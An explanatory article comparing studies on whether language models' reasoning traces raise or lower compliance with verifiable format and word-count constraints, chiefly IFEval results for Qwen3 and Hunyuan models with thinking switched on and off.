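# Does reasoning before answering help language models meet strict format and word-count constraints?

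## What is a strict constraint, and what does it mean for a model to reason first?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in response to a request. Many requests set rules for the form of the text as well as its subject, and some of those rules, such as a ban on commas, can be checked without interpretation. Since 2024, a growing number of models have been able to write out their reasoning, often at great length, before they answer. This has raised their scores in mathematics and programming, but its effect on how well they follow rules of form is much less clear. Researchers have found that it helps with some rules and hurts with others.

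A user might ask for a letter to a landlord that has at least 300 words, contains no commas and ends with the exact phrase "I look forward to your reply." A short program can check all of this by counting the words, searching for commas and comparing the end of the letter with the phrase. A rule that a program can mark as passed or failed in this way is a *verifiable constraint*. "Write in a warm tone" is not one, because two readers may disagree about whether a letter does so. There is no partial credit, so a letter of 299 words fails the length rule just as a letter of 30 words does.

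A model can break each rule in this request in a different way. It has to keep some track of length from the start of the letter to the finish. A single comma anywhere breaks the rule against commas. The closing phrase affects only the end of the letter, but the model has to reproduce it exactly and then stop. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, calls rules that need counting or coordination across the whole answer *planning constraints* and rules on exact local form *precision constraints*.

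### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces *tokens*, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token, while a rare word may take several. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the request and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, appends it, then repeats the process.

A model that answers in a single pass, with no outside tools, cannot delete or edit text it has already produced. If it puts a comma at the fortieth word of the letter, the comma stays there, however carefully it writes the remaining 260 words. It also has no word counter, so it has to infer the length so far from the text itself. A person with the same task would write a draft, run a word counter and go back to fix mistakes.

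A model can do this sort of work in a *reasoning trace*, the text it writes to work through a request before its final answer. The user usually does not see the trace. *HyperThink* (2026), a paper on making such reasoning more efficient, formally describes answering with and without a trace. Without a trace, the model draws the answer r from the distribution p(r | q), where q is the request, so the answer depends on the request alone. With a trace, the model first draws the trace c from p(c | q) and then draws the answer from p(r | q, c), so everything in the trace can influence the answer. The trace is usually much longer than the answer. Models typically learn to write it late in training, through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that succeed.

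The model cannot edit its trace or its answer, but this matters less in the trace. If a first draft of the letter contains a comma, the model can write a second draft without it. It can also number the words and restate the closing phrase. But even if the draft in the trace is flawless, the model must still write the actual letter token by token, and any mistake it makes then is as final as it would be without a trace.

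Only the final answer counts. Senthil Kumar removes the reasoning trace before scoring and runs the checking program on the answer that remains. Commas in the trace therefore don't break a "no commas" rule, and 2,000 words of reasoning don't count towards a 300-word minimum.

### IFEval and its scoring

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more verifiable constraints, drawn from 25 types. Some types concern vocabulary, such as including certain keywords, avoiding certain words, or using a given letter a set number of times. Others concern length, language, capital letters, punctuation, or how the answer begins and ends. Others require visible structure, such as a title in double angle brackets, a set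 number of bullet points, or output entirely in JSON, a data format that software can read.

Zhou and colleagues wrote each prompt by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base task. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to rephrase the remaining prompts. Then they checked and edited every prompt by hand. The final prompts contain 834 constraints, about one and a half each, so a typical IFEval prompt has fewer constraints than the landlord letter.

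An *exact length* means N words and no other number, while a *threshold length* means at least or at most N. IFEval's word rule is "Answer with at least / around / at most {N} words", and the benchmark has no constraint type for an exact word count. Even when a prompt sounds exact, the check is looser. For a "100-word advertisement", the program accepts anything from 100 words upwards, and for a "500-word startup pitch", it does not check the length at all. It treats a range such as 100 to 120 words as two thresholds. The number of bullet points or paragraphs, however, has to match exactly. Senthil Kumar mistakenly gives "write exactly 100 words" as an example of an IFEval constraint. The distinction matters because a model can do well on IFEval's word rule and still be poor at hitting a requested number of words.

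Zhou and colleagues score answers strictly and loosely. The *strict* score checks the answer as it stands, which is sometimes harsh. If the required ending is "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts it in bold, the asterisks break the match. The *loose* score also checks versions edited by removing the asterisks, deleting the first line (to skip openings like "Sure, here it is:"), deleting the last line, or any combination of these. Including the original, that makes eight versions, and the answer passes a constraint if any of them meets it.

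Each kind of scoring has two accuracy measures. *Instruction-level accuracy* is the share of all constraints that the answers meet. *Prompt-level accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint.

A real prompt shows how these differ. The sample entry in Google's *Dataset Card for IFEval* is a request for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in 300 words or more, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. Suppose a model replies with 305 words and four highlighted sections, and its only comma is in the opening line, "Sure, here is the summary you asked for:".

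| Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| At least 300 words | Pass | Pass |
| No commas | Fail | Pass, with the first line deleted |
| At least three highlighted sections | Pass | Pass |

Under strict scoring, the reply meets two of the three constraints and so fails the prompt. If the test had one more prompt, with a single constraint that the model met, its instruction-level accuracy would be three out of four and its prompt-level accuracy one out of two. Loose scoring is a little too lenient here, because the reply passes all three constraints even though no single version of the summary meets them all. Removing the eight-word opening line leaves only 297 words, but loose scoring checks each constraint separately and counts it as met if any version meets it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring passes some bad answers, particularly on word counts, and treat it as a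 complement to the strict score.

IFEval results can differ by several points depending on which of its four scores a paper reports. In the original tests, GPT-4 reached 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. Two papers' IFEval figures are comparable only if both use the same score.

### Three ways to compare

To learn what a reasoning trace contributes, a researcher needs two sets of answers that differ only in the trace. Published studies use three designs, and none fully meets this requirement.

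The oldest is *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the researcher adds a line such as "Think step by step" to the request. This changes the prompt but not the model. If more commas then appear in the letters, the reasoning may be the cause, or the added sentence may have distracted the model from the rule. A model that reasons on request also does so in the visible answer, so unless the researcher separates the reasoning from the letter, the checking program will treat both as the letter. A few IFEval prompts themselves ask for step-by-step reasoning. In one, the user asks how tall a growing colt will be in three years and wants the reasoning first, a line of three asterisks before the final answer, and a postscript at the end.

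Other studies compare a reasoning model with a similar model that doesn't reason first, often from the same developer and of similar size. Both models can receive the same prompt, but their training differs. A model that spent its last months of training on mathematics problems may have become worse at following format rules because of that training, and might do just as badly without writing a trace. The comparison helps people choose between the two models, but it is weak evidence about whether the trace itself helps.

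The cleanest design uses a single model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, defines a thinking mode as a control that sets the token budget for reasoning before the final answer. *Thinking on* and *thinking off* then mean running the same model weights (the model's learned numbers) with and without a built-in reasoning trace. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, lists Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B among the models with such a switch. Senthil Kumar uses the switch on five Qwen3 models and on four Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent. Each model receives the same 541 prompts in both modes, and the only change to the input is a signal in the template that the software wraps around the user's message. The software always picks the most probable token, which removes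 most of the randomness. When Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 runs with other random seeds, the gap between on and off varied by at most 0.55 percentage points at prompt level.

Even this design does not completely isolate the effect of reasoning. *HyperThink* explains that reasoning can be turned off in more than one way. The software may give the model an empty trace, or the developer may have trained the model to answer directly when it sees the "off" signal. In the second case, a gap between the modes partly reflects how well the developer trained each of them. The evidence is also narrow, because most controlled comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of these are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Extending a pattern found in Qwen3 to other models is therefore only a reasonable guess.

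### What "off" leaves in place

A model with its trace turned off can still reason in its visible answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in six open and commercial models with thinking off (or, for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, at its minimal setting). They used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the text before each final answer contained an actual step of inference. By this measure, the models reasoned in about 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of responses to open-ended ones. Adding the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" lowered the open-ended figure only to 62%, and accuracy fell too.

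These tests used question answering, and their open-ended questions were mathematics problems, which are hard to solve without some working. A letter to a landlord needs no derivation, so the rate may be much lower there. But the effect also appears in Qwen3-8B, whose model family provides much of the controlled evidence. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), which proposes separate parts of the network for thinking and non-thinking modes, counts "reflective" tokens, a sign that a model is reasoning as it writes. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B produced 113 such tokens with thinking off, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, produced none.

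So an on/off comparison measures what a separate trace adds to the reasoning the model already does in its answer. For format rules, where the model reasons matters as much as how much it reasons. A note such as "about 150 words so far, keep going" is harmless in a trace, but in the middle of a letter that must contain no commas, it breaks the rule.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions in their reasoning traces as well as in their answers. It gave six open-weight models 300 questions with rules such as "no commas" or "capital letters only", applied either to the trace or to the answer. Traces complied 15.6% of the time on average and answers 57.3%, so a trace that breaks a rule is normal and doesn't by itself indicate that the answer will break it too.

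## Does reasoning first raise or lower the overall rate of compliance?

Reasoning first raises the overall rate of compliance in some tests and lowers it in others. When researchers switch a built-in reasoning trace on and off in the same model, the overall IFEval score usually changes by less than five points, in either direction. The largest reported falls, of up to 16 points, come from chain-of-thought prompting. In Qwen3, the model family with the most evidence, whether the score rises or falls depends on how the experimenter runs the model.

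### The fall under chain-of-thought prompting

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, drew attention to the possibility that reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. They gave each model the same requests with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and scored the answers. Their preprint covers 15 models, ranging from open-weight models with one billion parameters to commercial ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models scored lower with the added instruction. The NeurIPS version of the paper covers more than 20 models and reaches the same conclusion.

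They also used ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 longer instructions whose requirements depend on one another. One part of a request may apply only if a condition holds, for example, or may build on an earlier step. If an answer fails a requirement that others depend on, it fails those too. Programs check some of the requirements and a language model judges the rest, so ComplexBench is a broader test than IFEval and a less strict one. Every model scored lower on it with chain-of-thought prompting. The preprint's results for seven of the models, in per cent, were:

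| Model | IFEval, plain | IFEval, step by step | ComplexBench, plain | ComplexBench, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
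| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

Reasoning first lowered every score except Mixtral's on IFEval, but the size of the drop varied widely. Llama-3-8B lost 16 points on IFEval and less than one on ComplexBench, while DeepSeek-V3 barely changed on either.

These results are good evidence that adding "think step by step" to a request with format rules is risky. They are weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because the added sentence also changes the prompt. The exact scores may also depend heavily on the test set-up. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives much higher IFEval scores for some of the same models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets 71.2% there and 63.6% in the plain condition of Li and colleagues. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, the figures are 39.9% and 16.8%. Li and colleagues' scores should be higher, since they used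 loose instruction-level scoring, which is more lenient than the Qwen team's strict prompt-level scoring. Something in their set-up seems to have lowered these models' scores even without the instruction to reason step by step.

Li and colleagues also compared two models with their reasoning counterparts. On IFEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% and its reasoning version 90.2%, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and DeepSeek-R1 83.3%. On ComplexBench the gaps were 0.8 and 0.1 points. These gaps are far smaller than the drops for Llama-3-8B or Claude 3.5 Haiku, which might suggest that built-in reasoning lowers compliance less than prompted reasoning does.

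But chain-of-thought prompting also lowered the same two models' scores only slightly, by 0.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.9 for DeepSeek-V3. The gaps may be small because these strong models follow format rules however they reason. For DeepSeek, switching to the reasoning model lowered the IFEval score more than adding the prompt did. Li and colleagues also caution that the two models in each pair may differ because of extra training.

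### Switching the trace on and off

Senthil Kumar's on/off test keeps the user's request and the model's training the same. The table shows strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval, in per cent. A *flip* is a prompt that passes in one mode and fails in the other.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) | Prompts that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 20.1 |
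| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 11.5 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 | 24.4 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 21.6 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 23.5 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 18.9 |

All five Qwen3 models do slightly worse with thinking on. Three of the four Hunyuan models do slightly better, and the fourth is unchanged. Senthil Kumar finds a similar pattern at the instruction level, where the Qwen3 models lose between 0.60 and 2.99 points.

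The last column shows much more change than the overall scores do. Qwen3-14B is the clearest case. With thinking off, it passes 414 of the 541 prompts. With thinking on, it fails 29 of those 414 but passes 26 that it failed before, for a total of 411. So 55 prompts change outcome, while the total falls by only three. Hunyuan-7B has the same score in both modes, yet almost a quarter of its prompts change outcome. For these models, turning thinking on or off hardly affects the average, but it quite often decides whether the answer to a particular request passes.

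The flips also show that the small overall changes may be due to chance. Qwen3-1.7B had the biggest fall, with 64 prompts getting worse and 45 getting better. If each of those 109 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twelve. Chance could even more easily explain the splits for the other four Qwen3 models. All five models moved in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but weaker evidence than five independent experiments would give, because the models are closely related and were tested on the same prompts.

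It is also unclear how many of the flips are due to reasoning itself. In either mode, a model that writes two different answers to the same request will sometimes pass with one and fail with the other. If its letters usually run to about 300 words, for example, some will meet a 300-word minimum and others will just miss it. Senthil Kumar does not report the flip rate between two answers written in the same mode, which would be a fair baseline. The repeat runs with new random seeds don't provide one, because they use *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token, so changing the seed has almost no effect. It would be much harder to attribute the flips to chance if their direction depended on the type of rule.

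### The same models under the developer's settings

The Qwen team ran the same kind of comparison on its own models and got the opposite result. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which also uses strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval, thinking raises the score at all eight model sizes.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) | Change in Senthil Kumar's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.5 | 59.2 | +4.7 | not tested |
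| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 | 72.5 | +4.3 | −3.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.2 | 81.9 | +0.7 | −2.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 85.0 | +2.0 | −1.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8 | 85.4 | +0.6 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.7 | 86.5 | +2.8 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 | 85.0 | +1.8 | −2.22 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83.2 | 83.4 | +0.2 | not tested |

Each IFEval prompt is worth a little under 0.2 points, so the largest model's gain amounts to one prompt and the 14B model's to about three. The two smallest models each gain more than 20 prompts. The Qwen team also ran Multi-IF, an instruction-following test in eight languages, and thinking again improved scores at every size, by 1.4 to 6.5 points.

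The two studies differ most obviously in how the software picks tokens. Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding in both modes. The Qwen team had the software draw at random from the more probable tokens, with a temperature of 0.6 for thinking and 0.7 for non-thinking. (A lower temperature makes the draw favour the most probable tokens more strongly.) Qwen tells users in its model documentation not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode, because it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions". The model can get caught in a loop because each repetition makes the next one more likely, and a long reasoning trace gives this many more chances to happen than a short letter does.

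If a reasoning trace loops until the model reaches its output limit, the model never gives a proper answer, and the prompt will usually fail for a reason that has little to do with commas or word counts. Such loops could explain some of the loss that Senthil Kumar measured. With thinking on, the average answer got longer at every Qwen3 size, by 11 to 67 words, but the median length rose only for the smallest model. A few very long answers would produce that pattern, and those answers might be loops.

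The output limit could also matter. The Qwen team allowed 32,768 tokens in both modes, which leaves plenty of room for a reasoning trace and an answer. Senthil Kumar reports a limit of 4,096 tokens for a later experiment on the models' internal activity but doesn't report one for the main comparison. If the main comparison used a limit that low, it would have cut off some traces before the answer began but hardly affected a model that answers directly.

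Greedy decoding in thinking mode is unlikely to explain the whole difference. For the five models in both studies, the Qwen team's thinking scores are 9 to 14 points higher than Senthil Kumar's, but its non-thinking scores are also 6 to 8 points higher. The non-thinking gap may come partly from the effect of greedy decoding on direct answers and partly from another difference in set-up. The differences in set-up changed the scores several times as much as switching thinking on or off did.

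The Qwen team's comparison may make thinking look more helpful than it is. On IFEval, the team applied a *presence penalty* of 1.5 only in non-thinking mode. This penalty makes the model less likely to reuse any token that has already appeared. Some IFEval constraints require repetition, such as using a keyword several times or copying out the request before answering it, so the penalty may have lowered the non-thinking scores. The team was also testing its own product in settings it had chosen.

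Training also affects the comparison. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3-32B scored 78.4% with thinking on or off before its final stage of reinforcement learning, which included rewards for following instructions. Afterwards, it scored 85.0% with thinking on and 83.2% with thinking off. Since the 1.8-point gap appeared only in that stage, a different final stage might have produced a different gap.

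With the settings Qwen3's developer recommends, the best estimate is that thinking slightly raises the overall IFEval score, with perhaps almost no gain for the larger models. With greedy decoding, thinking is more likely to lower the score slightly. Neither study supports the claim that reasoning generally makes these models much better or much worse at following format rules.

### Broader tests of instruction following

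Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that thinking helps in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. The paper is mainly about a training method, but before applying it, they tested Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with thinking on and off. They used Qwen's recommended sampling settings and averaged three runs.

The study used three benchmarks, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, that score answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each request. Experts wrote AdvancedIF's rubrics, and FollowBench adds constraints to a request one level at a time. Thinking raised all nine of the benchmarks' measures for both models. The share of AdvancedIF answers that met every criterion rose from 18.1% to 23.9% for the 1.7B model and from 30.9% to 41.1% for the 4B model, a much larger gain than any in the on/off comparisons on IFEval.

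Many of these criteria, though, concern what an answer says rather than its form. ComplexBench has a separate score for output format and length, which is the closest of the nine to the subject here. Qwen3-1.7B's score on it rose only from 50.70% to 51.47%, not much more than the variation between runs, while its score for requirements about meaning rose from 53.62% to 60.07%. The 4B model gained about two points on format and length and nearly four on meaning. So reasoning seems to help small Qwen3 models understand and cover a complicated request more than it helps them with the form of the answer.

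Yoon and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens in thinking mode but only 2,048 in non-thinking mode. The higher limit makes room for the reasoning trace, and most direct answers fit easily within 2,048 tokens. However, the lower limit may have cut off a few long answers, slightly widening the gap between the two modes.

Compliance on ComplexBench rose in Yoon and colleagues' study but fell for every model in Li and colleagues' study, possibly because the two studies got models to reason in different ways. Li and colleagues added an instruction to reason, mostly to models that had no built-in thinking mode, while Yoon and colleagues switched on a mode that Qwen had trained its models to use. Being told to reason may well be worse for compliance than having learned to do it, but no one has tested that directly by running both methods on the same model with the same sampling settings.

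Thinking also goes with higher scores on *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against the habits models pick up in training. The Thinking version of Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 54.2% on one of the benchmark's two language versions, compared with 40.3% for the Instruct version, and led by 27 points on the other. The Thinking version of the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B led by 19 and 30 points. Thinking plausibly helps a model notice an unusual request before it starts answering in the usual way. But Qwen trained the two versions separately, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. In one of the eight categories, the larger Thinking model did worse, scoring 5.9% to its Instruct counterpart's 34.8%.

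### Model size and newer models

The loss from reasoning does not consistently shrink as models grow. In Senthil Kumar's test of Qwen3 models, it falls steadily from 3.52 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.55 at 14 billion, then rises to 2.22 at 32 billion. In the Qwen team's results, the gain from thinking is also largest in the two smallest models, with no clear trend among the larger ones. Small models thus seem more sensitive to turning thinking on, whether that helps or hurts in a given set-up. With chain-of-thought prompting, Llama-3.1-70B lost 8.3 points on IFEval, exactly as many as Llama-3.2-1B.

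For newer models, the closest comparison of the same model with and without thinking comes from *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how accurately models handle individual characters. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B got 89.9% of answers exactly right with thinking off, and fewer with thinking on. Google's open-weight Gemma4-31B did nearly the same in both modes on four tasks where its scores were already close to perfect. Character-level skill matters for some format rules, but these tasks do not ask a model to write a letter or an essay while following a rule, so they are only weak evidence of how the same models would do on IFEval.

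The leading commercial models are harder to assess. Many of them let the user choose how much effort to spend on reasoning, so one could run IFEval at each setting and see whether compliance rises or falls, but no such results appear to be public for the current models. The nearest source of regular scores is IFBench, a newer benchmark with a wider range of checkable constraints. Yoon and colleagues report that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, uses only IFBench to measure instruction following. They also ran frontier models on IFBench, but compared different models rather than one model at several levels of effort, so the scores do not show what reasoning contributed.

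The IFEval comparisons with reasoning on and off cover only models well behind the current frontier. The largest open-weight model is Qwen3-235B-A22B and the only commercial one is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025. Reasoning barely changed either model's score, which fits the idea that strong models lose little overall by reasoning first, but two older models are not enough to establish this for current ones.

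## Which constraints does reasoning help, and which does it hurt?

In the models for which the evidence is best, reasoning tends to help with rules that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, and to hurt with rules that one stray word or character can break. These effects partly cancel out in the overall IFEval score, which helps explain why it changes so little. They are averages, though, and each group of rules has exceptions.

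### The split in Qwen3

Senthil Kumar compared pass rates with thinking on and off for each of IFEval's 25 constraint types, using Qwen3 models of five sizes, then sorted the types into three groups. The last column shows the change in pass rate when thinking is on, pooled over all five models.

| Group | Constraint types | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Number of words (at least or at most N); frequency of a given letter; number of highlighted sections; number of placeholders; number of paragraphs with a fixed first word in one of them | +5.3 |
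| Precision (9 types) | All capitals; all lowercase; no commas; quotation marks around the answer; fixed ending; repeating the request first; two separate responses; postscript; response language | −8.5 |
| Neutral (11 types) | Number of paragraphs, sentences or bullet points; marked sections; keywords to include; keyword frequency; forbidden words; number of words in capitals; title; choice from fixed options; JSON | +0.6 |

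In the landlord letter, the 300-word minimum is a planning constraint, while the comma ban and the fixed closing phrase are precision constraints. If the results for this letter matched the IFEval average, turning on thinking in Qwen3 would make the letter more likely to reach 300 words but less likely to meet the other two constraints.

Planning constraints make up about a fifth of the benchmark (773 of the 3,868 results in one of Senthil Kumar's later analyses), so a gain of 5.3 points on them adds only about one point to the overall instruction-level score. The loss on precision constraints is larger than that gain, so the five Qwen3 models lose 1.9 points on average.

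Thinking also causes some failures among the planning constraints, the group it helps. Among those 773 results, it turned 73 failures into passes and 39 passes into failures. The other 661 had the same outcome in both modes.

The constraint types don't divide as neatly as the group names suggest. Limits on the number of sentences or bullet points require counting across the whole answer, yet both are in the neutral group. Thinking also had no stable effect on forbidden-word or JSON constraints, even though one forbidden word breaks a rule just as one comma does, and a stray character can make JSON invalid. So the definition of a new rule is only a rough guide to whether thinking will help with it.

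The word-count type also combines minimums and maximums, which reasoning may affect differently. If thinking makes a model write more, the model will meet more minimums and exceed more maximums. A single pass rate for "number of words" can't show whether that happened.

### A fairer test on Hunyuan

The Qwen3 figures are partly circular, because Senthil Kumar used the results to form the groups. He classed a type as a precision constraint if thinking consistently lowered its pass rate, and as a planning constraint if its change was positive or near zero and it clearly required counting, structure or coordination. The rest were neutral. Even if every change were noise, this procedure would produce one group that seemed to lose from thinking and another that seemed to gain.

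Chance alone is unlikely to explain why scores fell consistently for nine constraint types. Suppose "consistently" means a fall at all five model sizes, and that the score at each size was equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. Then, on average, fewer than one of the 25 types would land in the precision group by chance. The five models are closely related and answered the same prompts, so chance could produce more than that, but nine would still be a lot. The circularity is a bigger problem for the size of the effect, because Senthil Kumar picked out the types that fell. The 8.5-point loss therefore probably overstates what the same types would lose in a new test.

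The four Hunyuan models test this grouping. Senthil Kumar fixed the labels before looking at their results, so the grouping could have failed to fit them.

| Change (points) | Hunyuan-1.8B | Hunyuan-4B | Hunyuan-7B | Hunyuan-A13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Precision | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Neutral | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

With thinking, every model did better on planning constraints and worse on precision constraints. This is the best evidence that the effect of thinking depends on the type of constraint, particularly because thinking helps overall in only one of the two model families. This consistency also makes it harder to dismiss the changes in results between modes as random variation.

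The Hunyuan and Qwen3 gains aren't directly comparable because they are averaged differently. The Hunyuan table averages over constraint types, so a type with few prompts counts as much as one with many, while the Qwen3 figures pool individual results. An average gain of +20.1 for Hunyuan therefore doesn't mean that reasoning helped four times as much as a gain of +5.3 for Qwen3.

A scoring fault could also have exaggerated the split in both families. Senthil Kumar's scoring deletes the text between the trace's opening and closing markers. If a looping model never writes the closing marker, this step may delete nothing, and the checking program would treat the unfinished trace as the answer. A long trace would easily pass a 300-word minimum but fail the precision constraints, because it would be full of commas and lack the required closing phrase.

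It is possible, but not clear, that this happened. Only 3,868 of the 4,170 constraint results that the five Qwen3 models produced with thinking on had a valid trace. The planning gain doesn't depend on the results without one, since the 73 fixes and 39 breakages that make up its net 4.4 points come from results with a trace. The precision loss is less certain. It shrank from 8.5 points to about two when Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, which would exclude most runaway traces along with any answers that were simply longer.

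*CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of literary-themed writing instructions in Brazilian Portuguese, provides some evidence on a stronger commercial model. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's strict accuracy from 91.5% to 98.5%. So few failures remained that reasoning can't have greatly reduced compliance with any common type of rule in that test. Across all the models in *CAPITU*, answers obeyed rules that forbid something 99.1% of the time, compared with 87.9% for rules about structure. A ban that small Qwen3 models break when they reason may be easy enough for a stronger model to obey with or without reasoning.

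### Individual answers

Li and colleagues approached the question by reading the answers. They went through all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, looking for cases where reasoning changed whether an answer met a constraint. Most cases fell into four patterns:

- Reasoning helps with format and structure, such as producing valid JSON or putting the whole answer in double quotation marks.
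- Reasoning helps with unusual demands on wording, such as using the letter q six times, leaving out the final full stop, or writing exactly 15 words in capitals.
- Reasoning hurts when the model concentrates on content and neglects simple rules. It may exceed a word limit, copy the request inexactly, or carry on after the required ending.
- Reasoning hurts when the model adds something it was not asked for, such as an English translation in an answer that should be entirely in another language.

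Some of the successes involve rules from Senthil Kumar's precision group. In one example, a user asks Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name a fashion company, put the name in double angle brackets, and repeat the request before responding. The model skips the repetition when it answers directly but follows both rules when it reasons first. In another, a cover letter has to end with exactly "Call me at 631-481-4867". The model breaks this rule by adding a full stop when it answers directly, but not when it reasons first.

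The cover letter is the more convincing of the two examples. In its trace, the model notes that the phone number must be the last text in the letter, and the answer ends with the phone number. Li and colleagues describe the reasoning in the fashion example as a structured checklist, but that trace contains no mention of repeating the request. The model also settles on the name "Cipher" in the trace, then proposes "Thread" in the answer. It repeated the request after reasoning, but there is little sign that anything in the trace caused it to.

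The examples of harm can also be read in other ways. In one, the user asks the model to repeat the request and then write a hotel advertisement, without using any commas. The last sentence of the request tells the model to repeat everything above it, and that sentence contains a comma. The model passes without reasoning because it leaves the sentence out of its copy, but with reasoning it includes the sentence and breaks the rule. Li and colleagues say that reasoning distracted the model from a simple constraint, but it may just have made the model copy more thoroughly.

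In the other example, the task is to write a haiku in Italian without commas. The haiku itself has no commas, but it was marked as a failure, which Li and colleagues attribute to commas in the reasoning before it. It would have passed under Senthil Kumar's scoring, which removes the reasoning. The recorded result is also odd because the answer is marked as passing the Italian-only rule even though the reasoning is in English. If the scoring program sometimes counted reasoning as part of the answer, some of the fall that Li and colleagues measured under chain-of-thought prompting would be an artefact.

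The table compares the two studies on rules that both cover.

| Rule | Senthil Kumar: average in Qwen3 | Li and colleagues: cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | Falls | Successes and failures |
| Fixed ending | Falls | Successes and failures |
| Quotation marks around the answer | Falls | Successes |
| No commas | Falls | Failures |
| Response language | Falls | Failures |
| Letter frequency | Rises | Successes |
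| Number of words | Rises | Failures to stay under a limit |
| JSON | No stable direction | Successes |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the average can fall even when some answers improve. Suppose that 40 prompts require the model to repeat the request, and that thinking fixes three answers and breaks seven. The pass rate falls by ten points, but a case study could still report three real improvements. Case studies can show how reasoning helps or hurts, but we need pass rates to estimate whether it will help with the next request.

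The models also differ. Li and colleagues took their four worked examples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its thinking version, whose overall IFEval scores are only 0.4 points apart. When copying a request, Qwen3-1.7B may make mistakes that a much stronger model does not.

### Many rules at once

Most IFEval prompts contain only one or two constraints, so the model has little to keep track of. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) introduced IFScale, a test with 10 to 500 rules in a single request. The model must write a business report, and each rule requires the report to include a particular word, such as "accountability". The words come from annual reports that companies file with the US financial regulator. Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models, increasing the number of rules in steps of ten, and ran each level five times with different randomly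 selected words. A program checked each report for the required words.

The table gives the average percentage of required words that appeared in the reports.

| Model | 10 rules | 100 rules | 250 rules | 500 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort (reasoning) | 100.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| o3, medium effort (reasoning) | 98.0 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
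| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 98.0 | 86.8 | 49.1 | 30.9 |
| Grok 3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
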